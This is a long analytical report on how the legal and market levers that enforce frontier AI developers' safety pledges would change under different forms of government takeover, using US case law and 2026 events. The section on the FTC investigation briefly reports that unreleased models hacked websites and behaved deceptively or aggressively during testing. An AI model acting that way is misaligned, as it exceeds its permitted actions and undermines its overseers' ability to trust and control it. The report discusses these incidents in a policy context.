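# Which enforcement levers on AI safety pledges lapse when a government takes over the developer

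## AI safety pledges and what gives them force today

An AI safety pledge is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its AI models. The most important pledges concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The best-known pledges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies make most of these promises voluntarily. A developer that breaks one faces consequences only if regulators, courts, shareholders, staff, the press or customers impose them.

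Nearly all of those pressures rest on the assumption that the developer is a private company. A takeover here means any step by which a government gains ownership or control of a developer, whether it buys the company, seizes it, or leaves it in private hands and gives it orders. Proposals for government stakes in AI companies already exist. Only some of the pressures would lapse after a takeover, and which ones do depends largely on American law, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States.

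### From the White House commitments to company frameworks

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and others joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do.

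A second set of pledges followed in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies initially signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks that defined an intolerable level of risk, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Three of them had not yet given access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

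The newest collective pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring of each model, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that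 companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

Most of the detail is in the companies' own frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, sets out protocols for detecting when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and for planning what to do then.

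### Which promises a company can break

A pledge has little force if nobody can tell whether the company kept it. Some of Anthropic's promises pass that test easily. Anthropic undertakes to:

- publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months;
- publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any model it has already analysed in public;
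- share the unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees; and
- commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year.

Most of these promises can be checked with a calendar or a headcount. Other parts of the same policy are less binding. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments", and it declines to bind itself alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. The precise promises therefore mostly concern reporting and procedure, and an outsider could detect a missing report far more easily than a reckless release.

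Google DeepMind's framework gives outsiders less to hold the company to. The company promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", and it decides what is appropriate unless the law requires their involvement. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the latest update with improvements, such as a higher security standard, but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

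Even a firm promise can depend on the company's own judgment. Anthropic must obtain an external review whenever a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. On November 10, 2026, the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based this determination on "what we expect from future models". In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic assessed that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Under the policy's wording, the duty to obtain a review seems to depend on the individual model, so the company could announce that it had met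 the threshold without yet having to obtain a review.

Anthropic missed a precise target under its first policy, which required it to evaluate its models every three months. It finished one round three days late. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed the delay and three other shortfalls, judged that all of them posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval to six months.

### How a company loosens its own pledge

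Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready in time.

Anthropic's stated reason for the loosening was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing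 protections and that it added the Risk Reports and the Roadmap to compensate. Anthropic also still has a conditional duty to delay, which applies, for example, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own.

OpenAI had moved in the same direction a year earlier. Under its previous framework, it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, the company said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). At both companies, the most serious promise now depends partly on what competitors do, which outsiders will struggle to check.

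A pledge is also easy to amend. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it after consulting a separate body of trustees, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. A government that controlled the board could probably use the same process to end the pledge without breaking it.

A company can also do more than it has promised. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", so a new owner could presumably reverse them just as freely.

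### What pledges achieve while every lever exists

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) provides the best measure of compliance so far. It scores each company against a rubric based on the 2023 commitments, using public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), and all scored at least 60%.

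These figures need some care because they record only what a company can show in public, so a firm that did the work quietly would score badly. Apple also signed a year after the first group. The researchers stress that much remains uncertain more than two years on. They found the wording often too vague to settle what a company had to do, and they identified the lack of any mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it as a design flaw.

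Still, these companies' scores ranged from 13% to 83% even though they all operated in the same country, under much the same regulators and courts, so legal pressure alone can hardly explain the gap. The firms that compete at the frontier, and whose reputations depend most on seeming careful, scored highest. A takeover would thus remove levers from a system that was already producing only partial compliance.

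### The example lab and the levers that reach it

The example lab is a hypothetical company listed on an American stock exchange. Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The lab has promised to test every frontier model before release for three dangerous capabilities: helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. It then releases a model without running the tests or first amending the pledge, and nobody disputes the facts.

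An enforcement lever is any pressure, legal or not, that makes breaking a pledge costly to the developer. While the example lab is in private hands, the main ones are these:

- The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, which is the kind of power behind its current probe of AI developers.
- State attorneys general can sue under their own consumer laws, and a few states now have statutes that make parts of a safety pledge binding.
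- People whom the model harms, and customers who relied on the promise, can sue for compensation.
- Shareholders can sue over misleading statements to investors, or bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors.
- Employees can report the missing tests, and whistleblower laws protect some of them from retaliation.
- Journalists and outside evaluators can find out that the tests never took place and publish the fact.
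- Customers, business partners and job candidates can go elsewhere.

Amodei gives some evidence that the last of these is effective. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages rivals become much more interested in the practice. He obviously benefits from telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff.

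### Sovereign immunity and three ways a lever can fail

Sovereign immunity prevents people from suing a government unless it has consented. The legislature gives consent through a waiver, a statute that allows certain kinds of suit. Congress has passed several waivers for the United States, each with its own limits. One may allow compensation for an employee's negligence, while another allows only an order that an agency change its conduct. Courts read waivers narrowly and resolve doubts in the government's favour. If no waiver applies, the judge dismisses the case without deciding whether the government did what the claimant alleges.

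If the government takes over the example lab before the untested release, a lever could fail in three ways.

If a lab has become part of a federal agency, sovereign immunity may bar suits over harm its model causes. If the model helps an intruder empty a customer's bank account, for example, the customer may have an ordinary legal claim, but no court will hear it unless a waiver of immunity covers it. Congress could pass such a waiver.

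The law may not cover the government. Many statutes impose duties on a "person" or a "corporation", and courts usually presume that such words exclude the United States. A waiver of sovereign immunity permits a suit but does not create a duty for the government to have broken, so Congress would also have to rewrite the definition to include the government.

A lever may also lapse because nobody is left with the standing or the motive to use it. Standing is the right to bring a particular case, and it usually requires a concrete injury of one's own. If the government has bought every share, the former shareholders can no longer bring a derivative suit over the release, even though the law on such suits has not changed. A regulator may keep full authority over the lab but have no motive to use it, because both answer to the same president. Levers that do not depend on law are vulnerable mainly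 in this way. Immunity does not stop reporters from writing or customers from leaving, but secrecy can leave reporters with nothing to write about, and a lab that serves only the government has no other customers to lose.

How many of these failures occur depends on which of four forms the lab takes after the takeover. It could become an executive agency or a government corporation, which is a company that a government creates or owns to do public work. It could become a government-controlled company, in which the government holds a majority stake or runs the business through a conservatorship, which gives an agency the powers of directors and shareholders. Or it could remain a private company with a minority government stake or under government orders. The following steps each cover who could still act against the example lab over the same untested model under each form.

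## Step 1: Identify the legal form of the takeover

A government can gain the same practical control over a lab by several legal routes. For example, officials could set a model's release date whether the lab is a federal agency or a private company working under government orders. But which enforcement levers survive depends mostly on the legal form.

### Four forms and their precedents

An executive agency is part of the government itself and has no shareholders. The closest American precedent for running private businesses this way is the federal takeover of the railroads during the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson took control of them at the end of 1917, and the new United States Railroad Administration ran them until March 1920. The companies still owned the track and trains, and the government paid to use them.

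A lawsuit from those years shows how a takeover can remove one lever and leave another. In *Missouri Pacific Railroad v. Ault* (1921), a railroad worker claimed unpaid wages, plus a penalty that Arkansas law imposed on employers who paid late. The Supreme Court held that the government owed him the wages, because Congress had consented to ordinary claims arising from the government's operation of the railroads, but not the penalty, because Congress had not agreed to let states punish the federal government. The railroad company owed him nothing, since it had not been running the trains.

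A government corporation does public work but has its own charter and board. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods and generate power. In 1939, the TVA and local public utilities bought the electricity system of a private rival, the Tennessee Electric Power Company. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, took over most of the private railroads' long-distance passenger trains in 1971.

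A government-controlled company keeps its ordinary corporate charter, but the government owns most of the shares or runs the business as conservator. The Treasury owned about 61% of General Motors after its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in 2013. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage-finance companies, went into conservatorship under their federal regulator in 2008.

In the mildest form, the company stays private while the government holds a minority stake or gives it orders. In August 2025 the U.S. government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. Two months earlier, without taking an ordinary ownership stake, it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives the president a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can also require companies to accept defence contracts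 and put them ahead of other work, even if the government owns no shares in them.

### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 American politicians and AI executives discussed public stakes of 5% to 50%. On June 5, President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering stakes in leading AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Under that plan OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and an investment fund would pass some of the profits on to Americans. A few weeks earlier the Commerce Department had set a precedent by agreeing to give $2.013 billion in grants to nine companies in the quantum-computing market in exchange for shares, including a reported 1% of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

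*OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes an early July report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, partly to ease political pressure over the risks of its models. Altman also suggested that other leading developers give up 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). If the reported motive is right, OpenAI would be giving up equity partly to ease the pressure that gives its safety pledges their force.

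Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half the stock of large AI companies. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and could never sell them. The president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, with the Senate's approval. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026).

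Besides collecting dividends, Sanders's proposed board would use its votes to block company decisions that hurt the public, and Fortune (2026) reports that the plan also includes seats on company boards. Exactly half of the votes would put a lab on the border between a minority stake and a government-controlled company. The fund could block any proposal that needed a majority and would need only one small shareholder's support to pass its own.

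As of early December 2026, none of these ideas appears to have led to a federal stake in a frontier developer. Roll Call considered the Sanders bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and the bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The general idea has wider support. Trump said in June that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics.

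### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about orders, not share ownership. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms governing the Pentagon's use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

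In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On February 24, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

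Anthropic still refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth then designated the company under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down Trump's ban, one designation, and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also noted that the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

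On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law covers any supplier able to manipulate how its product works, whatever the motive, though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product, and that the majority's reading would force Anthropic's replacement to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

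On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed pro-government rulings. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin's ruling against the wider boycott was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

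The government thus put heavy pressure on Anthropic over its safety limits without owning any of the company. Anthropic kept both limits, but it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A smaller developer might have given way. Anthropic could also refuse and then go to court because it was a separate company, whereas an office inside the Pentagon could have done neither.

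### First test: is the lab part of the government?

Three questions, in this order, decide whether a particular lawsuit against the lab can go ahead:

1. Is the lab part of the government? If not, it has no sovereign immunity.
2. If it is, has Congress waived immunity for this kind of claim?
3. If Congress has, does the law behind the claim cover the lab at all?

The first question is easy to answer for an office in a federal department, but harder for a corporation. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak for refusing to display his political billboard at Penn Station in New York. He relied on the constitutional right to free speech, which restricts only the government. Congress had stated in the statute that set up Amtrak that it was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court ruled that it was part of the government because the government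 had created it by a special law, to pursue public goals, and had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

Congress cannot exempt a body from the Constitution by calling it private, but it can waive that body's immunity from suit, and the Court had no doubt that the statute's disclaimer did so for Amtrak. A government-run lab could therefore be treated as the government when a user complains of censorship and as an ordinary defendant when a customer sues over a faulty product.

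The Court looked past the label again in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Freight railroads had argued that Amtrak was a private company, so Congress could not give it a role in setting standards that affected them. The Court held that Amtrak was a governmental body for this purpose too, because the government owned most of its stock, the president appointed most of its board, and Congress set many of its goals and heavily subsidised it. Judges would presumably look for the same facts at an AI lab, whatever the administration called it.

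Temporary government control probably does not turn a private company into a government entity. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that Fannie Mae was still a private company for constitutional purposes after almost nine years in conservatorship, because the government had not taken permanent control. If the Treasury bought 60% of the example lab in a crisis and planned to sell its shares later, as it did with General Motors, a court would probably still treat the lab as private.

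### Second test: has Congress waived immunity?

If the lab has become an executive agency, a claimant needs a waiver of sovereign immunity that fits the claim. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers some of the injuries that federal employees cause, and the Tucker Act covers most contract claims. The Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to set aside unlawful official decisions, but not to award compensation. Anthropic used that Act for part of its case in San Francisco.

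Government corporations usually have a much broader waiver. A typical charter lets the corporation "sue and be sued", and courts read that clause broadly even though they read most waivers narrowly.

*Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019) shows how far such a clause can reach. TVA workers were raising a fallen power line from the Tennessee River when Gary Thacker's boat hit it, seriously injuring him and killing his passenger. The TVA relied on the discretionary-function exception, which protects the United States from tort liability for policy judgements left to its officials. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to read that exception into the TVA's charter.

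The Court distinguished between commercial and governmental work. The TVA is as liable as a private utility when it supplies electricity as one would. It may still be immune when it does something only a government can do, such as taking land by eminent domain, but only in narrow circumstances, for example where a lawsuit would gravely interfere with that work. If the example lab had a charter like the TVA's and sold its model to businesses, a court would probably treat the release as commercial. The lab would have a better argument for immunity if it had built the model solely for the intelligence agencies.

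The TVA is unusually exposed to lawsuits, however, because Congress exempted it from the Federal Tort Claims Act. Most federal corporations have no such exemption, so injury claims against them must go through that Act and are subject to its discretionary-function exception, even if their charters contain a sue-and-be-sued clause. The drafters of a government lab's charter could therefore greatly widen or narrow the right to sue over injuries with a single sentence.

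### Third test: does the law cover the lab?

In *FDIC v. Meyer* (1994), the Supreme Court treated the reach of the law as a separate issue from immunity. A federal insurer of savings institutions had taken over a failed one and dismissed John Meyer, a senior employee, who claimed the dismissal violated his constitutional right to due process. The insurer had a sue-and-be-sued clause, so immunity did not block his claim. He still lost, because the Court held that people can seek damages directly under the Constitution only from individual officials, not from a federal agency.

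A mail-sack manufacturer met the same obstacle in *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), where it accused the Postal Service of trying to create a monopoly in producing the sacks. Congress had waived the Postal Service's immunity, but antitrust law applies to a "person", and the Court concluded that the Postal Service was not a person separate from the United States. Two years later, Congress partly reversed the result in a statute that also restored some consumer-protection liability.

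The status of a government corporation is less clear. In *Flamingo* the Court gave weight to Congress's decision to make the Postal Service an establishment within the executive branch rather than a corporation. A corporation that ran the example lab might therefore count as a person even though the Postal Service did not. The question would come up separately for each law that a claimant or regulator wanted to use, since each has its own definition of "person".

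### Why shares and orders do not bring immunity

A company does not become immune from suit when a government buys some of its shares. The Supreme Court settled this in 1824 in *Bank of the United States v. Planters' Bank of Georgia*, where the state of Georgia owned part of the bank being sued. Chief Justice John Marshall held that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company acts as a private citizen in that company's business. If the government held 5% of the example lab, customers, shareholders and regulators would keep every legal claim they had before.

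Regulators might be less willing to use their enforcement levers if the government owns part of the lab. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that such a stake raises questions about regulatory conflicts. Suppose an investigation into the missing tests cut the lab's market value by $10 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $500 million on paper, and one with a 50% stake would lose $5 billion. A $500 million loss is trivial beside the federal budget, so the financial conflict is weak at 5%. The political conflict could be stronger, particularly if voters received dividends from the shares and blamed the administration when those payments shrank.

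*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that Sanders's plan would give the government an incentive to ensure the companies never fail. The bill would forbid the fund to bail out AI companies, which partly answers this objection, but it would not stop a regulator from treating a company leniently because its dividends paid for public housing.

Sanders's best reply is that a public shareholder could block a reckless release in advance, whereas a regulator usually acts afterwards. This advantage depends on the fund's board being willing to use its votes. The president would appoint both the board and the heads of the agencies that regulate the company, so both safeguards could fail together.

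A company under government orders can also still be sued, but it gains new defences. Immunity normally ends a case at the start, whereas the company has to prove a defence, which generally protects only what the government required. For example, the Defense Production Act shields companies from damages and penalties that result from obeying an order under the Act. Government contractors have some similar defences.

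The example lab's defence would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the order. If officials set a delivery deadline that left time for the tests, the lab could hardly blame the order for its failure to run them. If officials told it to skip the tests, the defence would be strong. Anyone the model harmed would then have to turn to the government, which is immune unless a waiver applies, so an injured person could have nobody to sue.

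### When the owner is a foreign state

Foreign governments are also immune in American courts, but under a different statute with wider exceptions, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The Act extends a state's immunity to companies in which it owns most of the shares. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the state must own the majority directly, not through another company, and must still own it when the claimant files the suit. Two Israeli chemical companies failed this test because Israel had owned them only indirectly and had given up its interest before the suit began. An AI company that a state owns through an investment fund's subsidiary could fail in the same way, although it might still qualify for immunity as an "organ" of the state.

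The Act does not protect companies that are citizens of an American state. If the example lab is a Delaware corporation, it would gain no immunity of its own even if a foreign government bought every share.

An AI company incorporated in a foreign state and directly owned by that state would normally be immune, except for commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. Courts judge whether an activity is commercial by what the state did, regardless of its reasons. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court treated Argentina's bonds as commercial even though the government had issued them to deal with a currency crisis. Selling access to an AI model would almost certainly count as commercial too.

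US agencies face no general exception of this kind. A customer in Ohio might therefore find it easier to sue a foreign state's AI company over an untested model than to sue a US agency that supplied the same model. Collecting the money could be harder, because the Act limits which assets a successful claimant can seize, and the company may keep few of them in the United States.

### Classifying the example lab

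The table applies the three tests to each form of a US takeover, using the earlier example of an intruder who empties a customer's bank account with the model's help.

| Form after the takeover | Is the lab part of the government? | Can the customer sue the lab's operator? | Do laws that regulate a "person" cover the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Yes | Only through a waiver, probably the Federal Tort Claims Act | Usually not |
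| Government corporation | Yes for constitutional claims, if the government permanently appoints most directors | Yes if its charter allows it, but the claim may still have to go through the Federal Tort Claims Act | Uncertain; it depends on the charter and on each law |
| Government-controlled company | Probably not, if control is temporary | Yes | Yes |
| Private company with a minority government stake or under government orders | No | Yes, but orders may give the lab a defence | Yes |

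A permanent majority stake is the hardest case to classify. No special law would have created the lab, so it would not meet all the conditions in *Lebron*. But in the later Amtrak case the Court gave great weight to practical control, and a judge might do the same for a lab that the government never intended to sell. Sanders's fund would hold its shares permanently, although half of the votes would not by themselves let it appoint most of the directors.

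A takeover might also split the lab. The government could move the team that trains the models into an agency and leave the sales business in private hands. The customer would then have to find out which of the two was responsible for the tests and which released the model, and might need to sue both.

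## Step 2: Ask whether the Federal Trade Commission can still act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the clearest power of any federal regulator over a broken safety pledge. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and empowers the agency to prevent "persons, partnerships, or corporations" from using them. The ban covers promises that a company made voluntarily, but it may not apply to a government lab, which may not fall into any of those three categories.

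### How Section 5 reaches a voluntary promise

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair competition and added the ban on deception in 1938. Under the agency's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Shortly after the White House announced tech companies' AI commitments in 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* that the FTC could enforce them. The best precedents come from Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two defunct programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Joining was voluntary for American companies, but the FTC brought numerous cases against those that falsely told the public they complied.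 It has also challenged false claims of following the advertising industry's own code of conduct.

Careful drafting does not necessarily protect a company, because the FTC looks at implied claims as well as express ones, and at the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer. If a developer announces at the White House that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, it could therefore struggle to rely on a qualification deep in a policy document.

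The data-transfer cases are still an imperfect match for AI safety. Both programmes relied on FTC enforcement from the start, and many of the cases concerned a simple fact, such as whether a company had let its certification lapse. Kelley Drye also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom tested the agency's reasoning. None of the recent FTC cases on AI that DiResta (2026) reviews in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* concerns a frontier developer's safety pledge.

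Even so, the example lab would be a good first target because it made a specific promise and clearly broke it on a model it then sold.

### Pledges that are too vague or too remote from consumers

Many pledges would fail the deception test because nobody could show that they were false. Kelley Drye thought the 2023 promises to test for listed risks and to report a system's capabilities and limitations were specific enough to enforce. Promises to "prioritize" research or to keep "developing" safeguards were much vaguer. Google DeepMind's heavily qualified promise to involve outside parties has the same weakness, and Anthropic's openly non-binding Roadmap goals would be an even weaker basis for a case.

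Other pledges are precise but matter little to customers. For example, few people would choose a chatbot because Anthropic shows its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so a breach of that promise might not be material.

The example lab could similarly argue that its customers didn't care about the tests, but this defence is probably weak, especially if the lab had advertised its caution. Tests for biological weapons do mainly protect the general public, most of whom never bought the model, and a household subscriber may not care whether the model can automate AI research. But the FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, and a bank or hospital choosing a model would want to know whether anyone had tested it for cyberattacks.

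A simpler way for any owner to avoid a deception case is to withdraw the promise before breaking it. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers. According to DiResta, the agency accepted that a company can change what consumers expect through a truthful disclosure, if the disclosure is prominent and not buried in the terms of service. The same reasoning would presumably apply to safety tests. If a new government owner clearly announced that the lab no longer ran them, later customers could hardly claim that the old pledge had misled them.

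### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI violated consumer-protection law. The agency opened the inquiry in summer 2026 and disclosed it about two weeks before it issued subpoenas in mid-October (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The disclosure came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously made public (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). In some of them, unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during testing.

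On October 14 the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that let it gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages. The demands covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use these documents to build a deception case over a safety pledge by comparing what a company did with what it told the public.

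On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson for the agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic began pitching its stock market listing to investors that same day (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). It warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, and that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. As of early December, the demands for testimony were the latest reported step.

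The investigation has had some effect before any finding of wrongdoing. Anthropic had to describe it to investors as a business risk, and both companies must hand over internal records that no journalist or customer could demand.

### What the agency can obtain

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge or in federal court. Most cases end with an order that controls what the company may do and say. For example, the FTC alleged that Workado had exaggerated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. The final order forbids the company from making false or unsupported claims.

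Some recent orders went further. DiResta describes a proposed order against Air AI, which allegedly misled small businesses about how much they would earn with its product. The order includes an $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities. In another case, over online shops that supposedly ran on AI-powered software, the proposed settlement would impose a $15.7 million judgment but suspend part of it because the defendants could not pay.

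The FTC would find it harder to obtain money from the example lab. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its main power to seek court injunctions to make companies repay consumers. The FTC has stronger financial powers when a company breaks one of its specific rules or an earlier order. Facebook, for instance, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. For a first offence over a safety pledge, the FTC would therefore probably order the lab to tell the truth about its testing, perhaps with outside audits. The lab would face large fines only if it broke that order.

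### Whether Section 5 covers a government lab

After a takeover, the lab's legal status could matter more than its conduct, because the FTC can act only against "persons, partnerships, or corporations". If the lab became an office inside a federal department, it would not be a partnership or a corporation, so the FTC would have to argue that it is a person.

The agency lost a similar argument about state governments. In the 1970s it began to study state laws that stopped optometrists from working for chain stores or opening branches in shopping centres, and it concluded that these restrictions raised prices and reduced the quality of eye care. In 1989 it issued a rule that declared such laws unfair. The rule defined "person" to include any "other entity" so that it would cover the states themselves.

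In *California State Board of Optometry v. Federal Trade Commission* (1990), the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. The court reasoned that "person" does not ordinarily include a sovereign government. An agency may regulate states acting as sovereigns only if Congress has clearly given it that authority, and the court found nothing in the text or history of the FTC Act that did so. The merits of the FTC's case against the optometry laws did not affect the outcome.

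The decision left open whether the Act covers a government's business activities. The D.C. Circuit asked specifically whether the Act covers a state "acting in its sovereign capacity", and it contrasted such acts with a public body's commercial ones. Only governments license professions. In a follow-up ruling (*924 F.2d 243*), the judges agreed that the antitrust cases limiting the states' exemption apply equally to FTC rules. The agency may therefore still reach some state and local measures.

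The FTC would probably lose if it used this distinction against a federal lab that sells chatbot subscriptions. The Postal Service also sells a commercial service, and that did not make it a "person" in *Flamingo*, the antitrust case in Step 1. In the FTC's favor, the lab would be acting like a business, and the optometry decision rested partly on the balance of power between Washington and the states, which is not at issue when one federal body regulates another.

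### What Congress had to change for the Postal Service

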